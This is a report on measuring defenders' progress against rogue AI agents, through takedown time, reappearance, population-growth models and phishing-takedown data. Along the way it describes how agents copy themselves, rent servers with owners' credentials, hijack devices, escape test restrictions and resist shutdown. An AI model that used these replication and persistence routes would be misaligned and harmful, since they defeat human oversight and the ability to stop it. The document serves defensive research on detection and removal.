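# Takedown Time, Reappearance and Cooperative Compute as Measures of the Balance Against Rogue AI Agents

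## Agent-run infrastructure and who can remove it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, carries it out through software such as a browser or a command line, reads the result and chooses again. Most agents work for a person or company that can switch them off. A *rogue agent* is one that keeps acting without the consent or effective control of any responsible person or organisation. In 2026 several AI laboratories disclosed that agents under test had got around their restrictions and attacked outside organisations. The disclosures also drew wide attention to the possibility that an agent might keep itself running on the open internet by renting or stealing computers.

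Three figures could help defenders judge whether they are gaining ground against rogue AI agents: how long an agent's infrastructure survives after someone finds it, whether and how fast it comes back after removal, and what share of the agent's computing comes through companies that act on reports. All three depend on what counts as an agent's infrastructure and who can remove it.

*Agent-run infrastructure* means the servers, accounts, model access and wallets that an agent uses to keep running. The server holds the agent's program and keeps it going around the clock. The model, which may sit on a different company's machines, makes the decisions. Accounts let the agent use hosting companies, email services and marketplaces, and money pays for the rest. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, express the need for money as a break-even condition:

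E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

To support itself, an agent must expect to earn at least enough over a day or a week to cover model calls, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. An agent that earns less can still run for a while on free hosting tiers, an owner's card left on file or stolen credentials.

Qu and colleagues call a system a "self-sovereign agent" only if it has four properties. It works without real-time human oversight (operational independence). It obtains and spends enough resources to need no fixed sponsor (resource autonomy). It can move, copy or restart itself across infrastructures, so that no single actor can easily shut it down (persistence). It also changes its behaviour and tools as conditions change (adaptive capability). None of these properties requires consciousness. The essay *on the loose* argues that an agent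 with a long-running objective may find it rational to preserve its computing, money, credentials and copies because losing them would frustrate the objective.

These properties describe what an agent can do. Whether it is rogue depends on who agreed to its activity and who can stop it. For example, a clumsy agent that runs on a dead person's credit card is rogue, though it is far from self-sovereign.

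### Text files and weights

How hard an agent is to remove depends in large part on what it has to copy to move. An agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that spread quickly in early 2026, consists of framework code that anyone can download and a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in total, that give the agent its instructions and manner. A separate model, typically a commercial one that the agent calls over the internet, does the reasoning.

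Such an agent can easily copy itself. It uses its owner's credentials to rent a virtual server, logs in, downloads the framework, copies its text files across and starts the program. Two instances then run with the same instructions, and the second may keep running after the owner has deleted the first.

Other agents have their own copy of their model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with the weights can run the model without asking the company that made it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, some twenty million times the size of the text files. A home connection that uploads ten megabits a second would need about nine days to send them, and the agent would need several high-end processors at the destination to run the model.

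Smaller models make it easier for a rogue agent to find computing power. In October 2026, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published experiments on self-replication by such models. According to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026), models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could already perform many of the individual tasks of self-replication, although they struggled to complete the whole process reliably. Anthropic also demonstrated replication across a simplified test network, and suggested that such models could gather computing power by hijacking cheap internet-connected devices. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw in Anthropic's post "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". He objected to the suggestion of an immediate crisis. His objection does not address Anthropic's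 remark that with a replicator of this kind "there's no centralized point to shut off", which is the claim that matters most for removal.

### Who can stop each kind

The company that supplies the model can stop an agent made of text files most directly, by closing the account the agent uses to call the model. The agent can then make no decisions until it finds another model. The company may also be well placed to notice the agent. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) is a study of how outsiders might detect uncontrolled AI, and draws on 14 expert interviews. It describes traffic to model providers as the most reliable structural detection point now available, because frontier reasoning runs through a small number of cloud companies.

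The weakness of this route is that the agent can switch models or hosting companies. Any sufficiently capable model will do, and several companies may host the same openly released model. Bollinger and colleagues note that buyers can currently get model access under a pseudonym. An agent can also split its work into requests that each look harmless.

A hosting company can stop either kind of agent by switching off its server, as long as the agent rents an ordinary machine from an ordinary host. But the host has to notice the agent first, and a small agent looks like any other web application that calls a language model. Unless it harms someone, the host has little reason to investigate. Hosting spread over many machines with no company in charge would be even harder to shut down. A project called Moltbunker advertised such a network for agents in early 2026, but the advertisement doesn't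 establish that the network works.

Banks and card companies can cut off an agent's conventional payments fairly easily, but they have much less control over cryptocurrency. Security researchers may find flaws that can disable many agents on the same framework at once, at least until its maintainers issue a patch. Internet providers and content delivery networks can filter traffic.

When an agent controls a copy of its own weights, the model's developer can neither block its actions nor take the copy back. Defenders have to target the agent's hosting, money and network access instead. If it runs on hijacked devices, there may be no hosting company to contact, only many owners who do not know their machines are infected.

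Switching off one server may also miss the agent. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence, each harder to stop than the one before:

- **Level 1:** a human sponsor supplies everything, and revoking the credentials ends the matter.
- **Level 2:** the agent pays its own way but still depends on one host or one identity-checked account, so closing that instance can disable it however full its wallet.
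- **Level 3:** the agent treats every server as disposable and starts new copies, and it persists if copies appear faster than defenders remove them.
- **Level 4:** the agent also changes its tactics as platforms respond.

Once an agent copies itself, defenders have to remove a *lineage*, meaning a set of copies that investigators judge to be the same agent or its direct successors.

### From start to reappearance

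In an invented case, an agent starts running on a rented server on 1 March. On 11 March a security researcher identifies the server as run by a rogue agent. She reports it to the hosting company on 12 March, and the company shuts it down on 15 March. On 22 March a colleague finds the same agent, recognisable by its text files and its wallet, on a server in another country. The five events are start, discovery, report, removal and reappearance. In this report, *discovery* is when any defender first identifies a piece of infrastructure as run by a rogue agent.

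| Interval | From | To | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | Start | Discovery | 10 days |
| Reporting delay | Discovery | Report | 1 day |
| Response time | Report | Removal | 3 days |
| Takedown time | Discovery | Removal | 4 days |
| Reappearance time | Removal | First sighting of the same lineage running elsewhere | 7 days |

Takedown time is the reporting delay plus the response time. It is easily confused with response time alone. In the example, the hosting company would report its response time of three days, the researcher would report a takedown time of four, and both would be correct. When a host finds the agent on its own machines, there is no reporting delay and the two figures are equal. Neither figure includes the detection lag, which accounts for ten of the 14 days the server in the example was online.

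Reappearance time also includes a detection lag. If the new server actually started on 17 March, the agent was offline for two days, and defenders took the other five to detect the new server. Defenders who detected it sooner would have recorded a shorter reappearance time for the same agent behavior.

Takedown time also differs between pieces of infrastructure. The host may remove the server on 15 March, while the model account stays open until April and the wallet stays usable permanently. A takedown figure is therefore of little use unless the report states which piece was taken down.

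### Hard cases for the definition

An agent counts as rogue if it fails either of two tests, consent and effective control. A person or organisation is "responsible" if it answers for what the agent does. Control is "effective" if the responsible party knows the agent is running and can stop it.

The developers of Conway, a platform launched in February 2026, claimed to have created an AI that could secure its own resources, reproduce and evolve without human intervention. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a Romanian news report, summarises a study in which Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, discusses this example. Because the creator approves of such an agent, whether it is rogue depends on whether the creator can still control it, and who controls its money is a good clue. Qu and colleagues distinguish agents that share a wallet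 with their developer, who can hinder them by withdrawing the funds, from agents whose copies each keep their own wallet. An agent is not rogue while its creator can still empty its wallet or close its server account, but it is rogue if the creator has given up every such means of control, even if he approves of it. A definition that exempted agents because their creators once consented would leave out those that are hardest to remove.

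A forgotten agent is one whose owner set it up, lost interest and never cancelled the card that pays for it. The owner could stop it in a minute but doesn't know it is running, so nobody is in effective control and the agent still counts as rogue. Removing it may take only one email to the owner. Forgotten agents are therefore worth recording separately, because many of them would lower the average takedown time and make defenders look faster than they are against agents that move to avoid removal.

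A criminal's agent can look like the most dangerous of the three and still fall outside the definition. In the summer of 2026, an agent attacked a decoy AI system set up by the security company Symantec and revealed all its instructions. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that the agent had more than 70 offensive tools, permission to run for up to 100,000 steps without human approval, and instructions for finding leaked keys and exposed models, so that each victim's computing could support the next attack. Although the headline calls the agent rogue, people built it, set its aims and stood to profit from the cryptocurrency miners it installed. As long as they can still direct it, it is a criminal's tool, and police can stop it by catching the criminal. Bollinger and colleagues likewise exclude malicious human use from loss of control.

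Whether an agent counts as rogue can change while it runs. If its operators went to prison and it kept running, it would become rogue when they lost the ability to stop it. Outsiders might not notice the change, so a defender who finds an agent's server may at first have to record the agent's status as unknown.

### What the evidence covers

Bollinger and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that they could not validate their detection frameworks against real incidents, "because none have been confirmed". They modelled an agent that escapes its developer and accumulates resources, and an agent that an institution deploys and that then exceeds its intended role. They also cite the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which identified 698 credible scheming-related incidents among more than 183,000 publicly shared transcripts of chatbot conversations. Those incidents are evidence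 of misbehaviour, but they do not show an agent keeping itself online.

More serious disclosures followed in the summer, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all reported that agents had attacked real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Even so, Sourbut (2026) wrote in October, in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, that breaking in and breaking out had happened but full escape remained hypothetical. Hayum's study, which reached the press in November, likewise calls the summer's agents "persistent" and reserves "sovereign" for the future danger of agents that obtain computing power, replicate across networks and resist shutdown.

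As of late November 2026, there was still no publicly confirmed case of a rogue agent sustaining itself beyond its developer's reach. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an OpenAI disclosure of 18 November about an agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic systems that month, a cabinet secretary passed on speculation about superintelligence, but IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. The lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring than it sounds, because a small agent that does no visible harm would be hard to notice.

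The laboratory incidents are weak evidence of how hard an independent agent would be to remove. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July ran on OpenAI's unreleased models during OpenAI's own tests. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says that they also took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, which would mean that OpenAI really did lose control of them. But OpenAI owned the models and could cut off access without persuading an outside company to act. A defender facing an independent agent would have to find the right host or model provider and then get a response from it.

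Most measured takedowns are of phishing sites, botnets and fraudulent accounts run by human criminals. Some of this data probably applies to rogue AI agents too, because a hosting company's response time depends on its staff and rules, which are much the same whoever rents the server. The data is a poorer guide to reappearance, which depends far more on the operator. Police can arrest a botnet's owner, but an independent agent has no owner.

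## What it means for the balance to shift

If defenders keep removing copies of rogue agents and new copies keep appearing, whether defenders are gaining ground depends on what they measure. The balance can mean whether the population of copies is growing, how many copies are active today, or how much of the time a given lineage has at least one copy online. Growth matters most for what defenders will face next year, while the number of active copies is a better guide to present harm. A company that one lineage keeps attacking will care mostly about how much of the time that lineage is online.

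These can point in different directions. Three copies that double in number every two months are a small problem today, but within a year they would outnumber a stable population of 120. An agent that never copies itself remains a population of one. But if each of its servers lasts 12 days and it always returns three days after removal, it is online for 12 of every 15 days, or 80% of the time, and its victims would be unlikely to think the defenders were winning.

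*Beyond the Blacklist* (Edwards, Moore and colleagues, 2012) derives the same kind of share for websites that attackers infect and administrators clean up. If a clean site becomes infected with probability ρ at each time step, and an infected site recovers with probability γ, the site spends a share ρ/(ρ + γ) of its time infected in the long run. An agent with a one-in-three chance of returning on any day offline, and a one-in-12 chance of removal on any day online, is again online 80% of the time. Infected sites do not infect other sites in this model, so the share of time online does not measure growth.

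The number of active copies depends on what counts as a copy. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models how populations of AI agents grow, and counts active AI systems rather than machines or processes. A controller and its subagents count as one unit if they act as one system. A new server adds to the population only if it results in another active system that can help add more systems.

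### A simple growth condition

The condition below is an illustration written for this report. Nobody has measured its inputs for rogue agents, and the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

A copy makes b new copies a day for as long as it runs. It runs undetected for U days (the detection lag) and survives for another T days after discovery (the takedown time), so it makes b(U + T) new copies in all. After defenders remove it, a replacement starts with probability p, perhaps because a dormant backup wakes up when the original stops answering. The average number of *successors per copy* is therefore:

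R = b(U + T) + p

If R exceeds 1, the population grows with each generation. If R is below 1, the population shrinks unless new agents keep arriving from outside. Epidemiologists use the same threshold, and *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* applies it to computer viruses. In that setting, R₀ is the expected number of further infections that one infected machine causes, and a virus with R₀ below 1 reaches almost none of the machines.

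Suppose a copy makes one new copy every 20 days (b = 0.05), runs undetected for ten days, survives for two days after discovery and has a 30% chance of being replaced. Then R = 0.05 × 12 + 0.3 = 0.9, and the population slowly dies out. The table shows the effect of changing one input. Its last column, explained below, gives the number of active copies if one new agent a day arrives from outside.

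| Change | R | Steady number of active copies |
|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0.05, U = 10, T = 2, p = 0.3) | 0.90 | 120 |
| Halve takedown time (T = 1) | 0.85 | about 73 |
| Cut takedown time to zero (T = 0) | 0.80 | 50 |
| Halve detection lag (U = 5) | 0.65 | 20 |
| Double detection lag (U = 20) | 1.40 | none: the population grows |
| Raise the chance of replacement (p = 0.5) | 1.10 | none: the population grows |

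In the last two rows the population starts to grow although takedown time has not changed. A copy reproduces at the same rate before and after discovery, so cutting a day from either period has the same effect. But detection lag is five times as long as takedown time in this example, so defenders have far more to gain from shortening it. Halving the lag does more to limit growth than making every takedown instant. If copies instead ran undetected for two days and survived for ten days after discovery, defenders would have more to gain from shortening takedown time.

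U and T have to be means over all copies. One copy that lasts 100 days makes as many new copies as 50 copies that last two days each, so the median takedown time can be short even while a few long-lived servers keep the population going. This is one reason to record the whole survival curve.

Research on computer worms can be used to check the b(U + T) part of the condition. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated defences against Code-Red, a worm that infected almost 360,000 machines in 14 hours in July 2001. Each infected machine in the simulation tried ten random internet addresses a second. With 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion addresses, an infected machine would take about 20 minutes to find its first victim. The defenders blocked each infected machine after a fixed reaction time, which included detection and response.

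Reaction times under 20 minutes held the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines over 24 hours. With slower reactions, infections rose steeply, and given unlimited time the worm would have reached every vulnerable machine. The growth condition gives the same threshold, because with no replacement (p = 0) and one new victim every 20 minutes, R reaches 1 when an infected machine stays active for 20 minutes. A defence that blocked machines one minute after detection would still fail if detection took 25 minutes.

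An average also leaves out chance, which matters when there are few copies. Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, in *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, treat a worm as a branching process, in which each infected machine produces a random number of new infections. In the example with R = 1.1, if copies reproduce at random moments, a population that starts from a single copy still dies out nearly four times in five. A few early outbreaks that die out are therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

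Defenders can't treat the reappearance share as p either. After a removal, investigators may find the lineage running elsewhere because a replacement has started, or because the removed copy had already reproduced. Only the replacement belongs in p, because b(U + T) already counts the earlier offspring.

### New agents from outside

Rogue agents do not disappear just because R is below 1. Developers may go on losing control of agents, and some people may release them deliberately. Suppose that one new agent a day enters the population from outside. With R at 0.9, it leaves an average of 0.9 successors, which leave 0.81 successors, and so on. Counting the original, each release leads to 1/(1 − R) = 10 copies. Each copy is active for U + T = 12 days, so the population settles at:

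(U + T)/(1 − R) = 12/0.1 = 120 active copies

Halving takedown time lowers this to 11/0.15, or about 73. That is almost two-fifths fewer active copies, although R fell by only 0.05. So takedown time can greatly affect the amount of harm even when it barely affects whether the population grows. The effect is this large because R was close to 1. If removed copies were never replaced (p = 0), the same improvement would lower the steady number only from 30 to about 24.

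Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, reaches a similar result with a model in which an authorised population of agents keeps producing unauthorised copies. If it produces them at a steady rate, their number levels off. If the authorised population grows exponentially, the unauthorised one eventually grows at the same rate, even though each unauthorised copy leaves fewer than one successor on average.

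In the example, if releases doubled every year, the number of active copies eventually would too, even with R still at 0.9. Takedowns would be working as well as before, and the growth would come from the developers and users who kept releasing agents. Anyone who looked only at the number of active copies would wrongly conclude that rogue agents were reproducing faster than defenders could remove them. Faster takedowns would lower the number for a while, but only fewer releases could stop the growth.

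### The delay before replacement

R has no term for how long a replacement takes to start. A replacement that appears after a month still counts as one successor, so a longer delay slows growth but cannot bring R below 1. If p is 0.5, R is 1.1 and every copy lasts exactly 12 days, the population doubles about every 63 days when replacements start at once, and about every 157 days when they take 30 days to start.

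The delay has a larger effect on time online. The agent that never copies itself and always returns is online 80% of the time if it stays away for three days, but only 29% of the time if it stays away for 30. When releases are constant, the steady number of active copies doesn't change, because each copy is still active for 12 days.

A longer reappearance time therefore helps the agent's victims, and in this example it gives defenders three extra months per doubling. They could use those months to improve detection, which does lower R.

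### When the assumptions fail

The growth condition assumes that defenders eventually find every copy, that the rates stay constant and that all copies are alike. Probably none of these assumptions would hold exactly for real agents. Copies that nobody ever finds would do the most damage.

Suppose that defenders miss 1% of copies, and that each missed copy runs for a year before its money runs out, leaving no replacement. In that year it makes about 18 new copies. The other 99% contribute 0.89 to R and the missed 1% contribute 0.18, which brings R to 1.07, so the population now grows. If defenders miss 2%, R stays at about 1.15 even when they remove every other copy as soon as they find it. If missed copies could run forever, missing any share above zero would be enough for growth. Recorded takedown times would not reveal the problem, because a copy that nobody finds has no takedown time.

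Moore and colleagues found a similar limit. In one set of simulations, the 100 best-connected internet networks filtered out the worm, covering 99.7% of the paths it could take. Against a worm that probed ten times as fast as Code-Red, even reaction times below one second could not keep infections under 18% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours, because the worm spread along the remaining 0.3% of paths. The parallel with missed agents is loose, since the gap was in filtering rather than detection, but in both cases reacting faster where defenders have coverage does not make up for the places where they have none.

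Rates may change as the population grows. Copying can slow down as easy targets run out. *SODEXO* (2012) models botnets that spread through social networks, and in its model the number of messages that reach uninfected users falls as the botnet expands. A large population may also be easier to notice, which would shorten the detection lag. But it could also generate more reports than staff can handle, which would lengthen takedown time.

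Crawley and Tanaka are more worried about collaboration. When agents in their model work independently, population size doesn't affect whether the population grows, just as in the condition above. When agents pool their efforts to break into computers, larger groups succeed more often, so a population grows only if it exceeds a critical size. In one worked example, a laboratory tests up to 16 agents and finds that their joint attempts succeed 10% of the time, although they would need 20% to offset their losses. A group of 16 would die out, but a group of more than about 463 identical agents would grow. If real agents behave like this, R could exceed 1 in the first large outbreak even if it was below 1 in every small outbreak that defenders had seen.

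It is unclear how much weight this deserves. Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy, and the published results they use as a consistency check cover only one, four and 16 agents on tasks other than adding new agents. The result also depends on how cooperation is modelled. In a version where agents in large groups interfere with one another, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents. Still, the model gives a specific reason not to assume that a value of R from a small population will hold for a large one.

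An average R can be misleading when copies differ. For example, if 95 of 100 copies belong to lineages with R = 0.8 and five belong to a stealthier lineage with R = 1.3, the average is about 0.83, which suggests decline. The population does shrink at first, to 49 copies after six generations, but by then the stealthier lineage makes up half of it. After 12 generations the total is 123 and rising, because takedowns have removed most of the copies that were easy to remove while the stealthier lineage has kept growing.

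Lineages can also help one another. In Cadotte's example, one lineage supplies stolen credentials and another supplies computing capacity. In his numerical version, each lineage alone shrinks by a quarter every generation. Together, starting from one unit each, they grow to a total of about 128 after 15 generations. Separate estimates of R for the two lineages would both be below 1 and would not show this growth.

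The growth condition assumes that defenders remove copies one at a time, so it leaves out an advantage they gain when copies are similar. When Moore and colleagues used a filter that recognised the worm itself instead of blocking individual machines, a single detection was enough to stop every copy, and defenders had two hours to react instead of 20 minutes. A model provider that learned to recognise one rogue agent's requests might be able to cut off its whole lineage in the same way, at least for a while.

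### Do slower takedowns mean that agents are winning?

Imagine that average takedown time rises from two days to five, and a commentator concludes that rogue agents are winning, in the sense that their population has begun to grow. The argument needs four premises:

1. Takedowns have become slower for comparable copies.
2. A copy that survives longer after discovery makes more new copies.
3. Detection lag, the copying rate and the chance of replacement have not improved.
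4. The slowdown is large enough to push R above 1.

Defenders can check whether takedowns have slowed, although a change in the mix of cases can create a false trend. Longer survival plausibly means more copies, unless hosts disconnect a server from the network right after discovery and delete it later. In the running example, the slowdown is large enough to push R above 1, from 0.9 to 1.05 with T at five days.

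The argument fails at the third premise, that nothing else has improved. Takedown times provide no evidence for it. If detection lag fell from ten days to five over the same period, R would be 0.8 and the steady number of active copies would drop from 120 to 50. The defenders would be doing much better even though takedowns would take more than twice as long.

Better defence can even lengthen takedown time. Investigators may leave a server running for a few extra days to trace the agent's backups. If that lowers the chance of replacement from 30% to 10%, R falls to 0.85 despite the longer takedown time. Earlier discovery can also lengthen takedown time, because the measure starts at discovery. A server that goes offline on its twelfth day has a takedown time of two days if a researcher discovers it on day ten, and five days if the researcher discovers it on day seven, but it runs for just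 as long and makes just as many copies in both cases.

The commentator could instead make the weaker claim that more copies are active than before. If releases are steady, any rise in R increases the number of active copies, so the slowdown in takedowns would not have to push R above 1. But the claim still assumes that detection, copying and replacement have not improved for defenders. Similarly, faster takedowns alone don't show that the balance has improved. If takedown time halves to one day while detection lag doubles to 20 days, R rises from 0.9 to 1.35.

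## How long servers survive after discovery

Security researchers have timed the removal of criminal websites since at least 2007, so takedown time is the easiest part of the growth condition to study. A server's takedown time is the time from its discovery to its removal. Discovery is fairly easy to date because somebody files a report or adds an address to a list, but removal is harder to date because a server that stops responding may only be broken, or its agent may have moved elsewhere.

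### When a server counts as removed

A monitor can count a server as removed the first time the server fails to answer. This is simple, but it counts every restart and network fault as a removal. A stricter monitor waits until the server has been unreachable for a set period, such as 48 hours, and then dates the removal to the start of that period. Defenders can instead wait for the host to confirm that it has suspended the server, which is the best evidence of a takedown but requires the host's cooperation.

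A server's measured survival time can change a lot depending on which event counts as the end. In an invented case, a researcher discovers an agent's server at noon on Monday. Late on Tuesday evening, the server goes offline for three hours while the host replaces a disk. At noon on Thursday, the agent, which has already copied itself elsewhere, shuts the server down and leaves. At noon on Friday, the host reads the researcher's report and suspends the account.

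The agent abandoned the server after three days, and the host never removed a running agent. All three measures of takedown time are therefore wrong. Treating the server's first failure to respond as the takedown gives about a day and a half, the 48-hour rule gives three days, and the host's records give four.

Abandoned servers therefore need to be recorded separately from takedowns. From outside the two look the same, but no defender shut down an abandoned server, and the agent may still be running somewhere else. If defenders count abandoned servers as removed, an agent that moves every two days will make its hosts seem quick to act. The host can often tell the difference, because it knows whether it suspended the account or the customer cancelled.

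Agents' servers are also harder to watch than criminal websites. A phishing page has to respond to visitors, so a monitor can load it every half hour to check whether it is still up. An agent's server may only make outgoing calls, for example to a model provider, in which case defenders probably have to rely on the host to confirm that it has been shut down.

### Servers still running when the study ends

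Some servers will still be running when a study ends, and researchers will lose track of others before then. In these *censored cases*, nobody saw a removal, so defenders know only a minimum survival time. Leaving out these cases makes takedowns look faster than they are, because the longest-lived servers are the most likely to be missing from the average.

A *survival curve* gives the share of discovered servers still running at each time after discovery. The usual way to draw one from incomplete data is the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958:

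S(t) = product, over all removal times up to t, of (1 − removals / cases at risk)

S(t) is the estimated share of servers still running t hours after discovery. The servers at risk are those still up and still under observation. At each removal, S(t) falls by the fraction of at-risk servers that went down. A censored server counts as at risk until observation of it ends, and it does not count as a removal.

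For example, defenders watch ten servers for 72 hours after discovery. Hosting providers remove five of them, at 4, 6, 10, 20 and 30 hours. The defenders can no longer observe one after 12 hours, and the other four are still up at the end.

| Hours after discovery | Event | Cases at risk | Multiply by | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Removal | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 6 | Removal | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
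| 10 | Removal | 8 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 12 | Lost from view | 7 | – | 0.70 |
| 20 | Removal | 6 | 5/6 | 0.58 |
| 30 | Removal | 5 | 4/5 | 0.47 |
| 72 | Observation ends | 4 | – | 0.47 |

The estimated median is 30 hours, the time at which the curve first falls to one half or below. Counting only the five removed servers would give a median of 10 hours.

The error is larger in hours for the mean, which the growth condition uses. The mean survival time of the five removed servers is 14 hours. The true mean is unknown because the curve never reaches zero, but even if every surviving server went down at 72 hours, the curve would give a mean of about 41 hours.

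The estimate assumes that a server lost from view was as likely to keep running as those that stayed in view. In this example, the assumption matters only moderately. If the host had removed the lost server at 12 hours, the median would be 20 hours, and if the server had run past 72 hours, the median would still be 30. The assumption could matter much more for rogue agents, since the agents that evade monitoring may also be the best at avoiding removal.

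Abandoned servers cause a similar problem. Suppose the server that went down at 20 hours was abandoned. Defenders could treat it as censored, but the agent may have left because it noticed that removal was coming, in which case its server was more likely to be removed than the others. It is safer to report abandonment as a separate outcome alongside removal. After 72 hours, hosts would then have removed an estimated 42% of the servers, agents would have abandoned 12%, and 47% would still be running (figures are rounded).

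### Phishing sites in 2007

Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, timed the removal of phishing sites, which are fake websites that trick visitors into entering their bank passwords. They took their cases from PhishTank, a public list of suspected phishing sites that volunteers check. They measured from when a site was first reported to PhishTank, which is close to discovery as defined here.

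Their system loaded every page twice an hour. If a site returned a "page not found" error, they counted it as removed. If it didn't answer, they kept trying for at least 48 hours. They also counted a site as removed if its page changed. They had observed that phishing pages stay the same while in use, and a change usually meant that a generic page had replaced the fake one. These rules let them date removals to within about half an hour. The rule about changed pages would not work for an agent's server, because its contents change all the time.

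Over eight weeks from February to April 2007, Moore and Clayton found 1,695 ordinary phishing sites that were alive at the first check. Of these, 57% were gone within 24 hours of the report, and the median lifetime was about 20 hours. The mean was 62 hours because a minority of sites lasted for weeks, including one that lasted for more than 17 weeks.

About half the reports in the period concerned one group, the "rock-phish" gang. It kept its fake bank pages on hidden servers and used hijacked machines to relay visitors to them. If one of these machines went down, the gang's domain names switched to another. In a later version, called fast-flux, each domain name pointed to five machines for a short time and then to five others. This method used up hundreds of machines a week.

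| What the researchers timed | Cases | Mean (hours) | Median (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing sites | 1,695 | 62 | 20 |
| Rock-phish domains | 421 | 95 | 55 |
| Rock-phish machines | 125 | 172 | 26 |
| Fast-flux domains | 57 | 196 | 111 |
| Fast-flux machines | 4,287 | 139 | 18 |

The typical fast-flux machine lasted 18 hours, while the typical domain lasted more than four days. The domain mattered more to victims because the scam worked as long as the domain pointed to any live machine. Moore and Clayton report that takedown efforts typically ignored fast-flux machines, so many of the 4,287 machine lifetimes probably ended when an owner switched off a computer or the gang stopped using it. Counting them all as takedowns would credit defenders with fast removals they did not make.

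#### The long tail

The lifetimes of ordinary sites fit a lognormal distribution, so their logarithms follow a bell curve. With time in hours, the fitted curve has μ = 3.01 and σ = 1.47. Its median is e^μ, or about 20 hours, and its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), or about 60 hours. Both are close to the observed values. About two-thirds of sites on this curve last between 5 and 88 hours.

Moore and Clayton explain the shape by the number of separate conditions that a takedown has to meet. Someone has to detect the site, the host may not be used to such requests, and the bank may not have a working relationship with the police in the right country. A site can stay up for a very long time if several of these conditions are not met.

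On the fitted curve, about one phishing site in 13 lasts more than a week, and these sites account for half of the hours that phishing sites spend online. If rogue agents' servers had similar lifetimes, the longest-lasting one in 13 would account for half of the copying after discovery.

Even slow removal reduced the number of victims. Moore and Clayton estimate that a typical site deceived about 18 people if it came down within a day of the report, and about eight more for each further day it stayed up.

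#### Differences between hosts

Moore and Clayton also compared five free web-hosting companies. The median lifetime of a phishing site was about seven hours at Yahoo, between 17 and 19 hours at three of the others, and 38 hours at by.ru. Yahoo was actually faster than its median suggests, because the researchers left out sites that were already dead at the first check, and about half of Yahoo's phishing sites were gone before they appeared on PhishTank.

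How long phishing sites last at a host also depends on which company they impersonate. Average lifetimes ranged from around 12 hours for the quickest banks to over four days for the slowest. The vast majority of the sites at the other four hosts impersonated eBay, while Yahoo's impersonated many different institutions, so eBay may have been responsible for part of the delay.

Takedowns also got faster with experience. Phishing sites began to appear at the Italian host alice.it in April 2007, and the company removed none until early May, after which it removed them much more promptly. Domain names ending in .hk and .cn also lasted much longer in the first month the gang used those endings than they did later. Moore and Clayton call this the "clued-up" effect.

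Few hosting companies have handled a report of a rogue agent, so the first takedowns will probably be slow. If takedown times then fall, it may only be because staff have learned what to do. Agents could also keep takedown times long by moving to companies that have never handled such a report, as Moore and Clayton suspect the rock-phish gang did with domain registrars.

### Who wants the server gone

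A year later, the same researchers compared several kinds of website to learn why some content is removed so much faster than other content. *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) concluded that the incentives of whoever requests removal mattered more than any other factor, including legal penalties and the criminals' methods of obstruction.

| Content | Who sought removal | Sites | Mean (hours) | Median (hours) |
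|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on hijacked machines, known to the company | Impersonated company | 105 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Phishing on free hosting, known to the company | Impersonated company | 240 | 4.3 | 0 |
| Phishing on fast-flux domains | Impersonated companies | 314 | 96 | 26 |
| Fake escrow services | Volunteers | 696 | 222 | 25 |
| Recruitment of money launderers | Volunteers, as a low priority | 67 | 308 | 188 |
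| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 2,585 | 719 | 288 |
| Pharmacies on fast-flux domains | Apparently almost nobody | 82 | 1,371 | 1,405 |

The medians are zero because most of these phishing sites had gone before the researchers' system first visited them, and the researchers counted such sites as having lasted zero hours. The 2007 study had excluded them. Much of the apparent fall in the median between the two studies, from 20 hours to zero in a year, could therefore come from the new counting rule.

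Online pharmacies on fast-flux networks lasted 14 times as long as phishing sites on the same kind of hosting, which is good evidence for the researchers' conclusion. The law seemed to matter less than one might expect. Phishing sites came down quickly even though courts almost never took part in removing them. Sites with child sexual abuse images stayed up for a month on average, although the images are illegal in nearly every country.

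Those images also show that even a motivated defender can be slowed down if it lacks permission to contact the host. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that wanted the images removed, told the researchers that it was not authorised to send removal notices outside the UK. It passed reports to police or to a partner hotline abroad instead, and each extra step could add delay.

A more direct comparison comes from phishing sites targeting two well-known brands owned by one e-commerce company. On free hosting, the sites the company knew about lasted 4.3 hours on average, while the 155 that appeared only on other lists lasted 115 hours. On hijacked machines, the averages were 3.5 and 104 hours. The brands and kinds of hosting were the same, so the missed sites probably lasted longer because nobody asked the hosts to remove them. These averages may somewhat exaggerate the gap, because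 a missed site that vanished within minutes might never have reached any list.

In these cases a defender had discovered the site, but the report never reached the organisation that had a reason to act. The hosts' response times would have looked excellent, because nobody had contacted them about the sites that stayed up.

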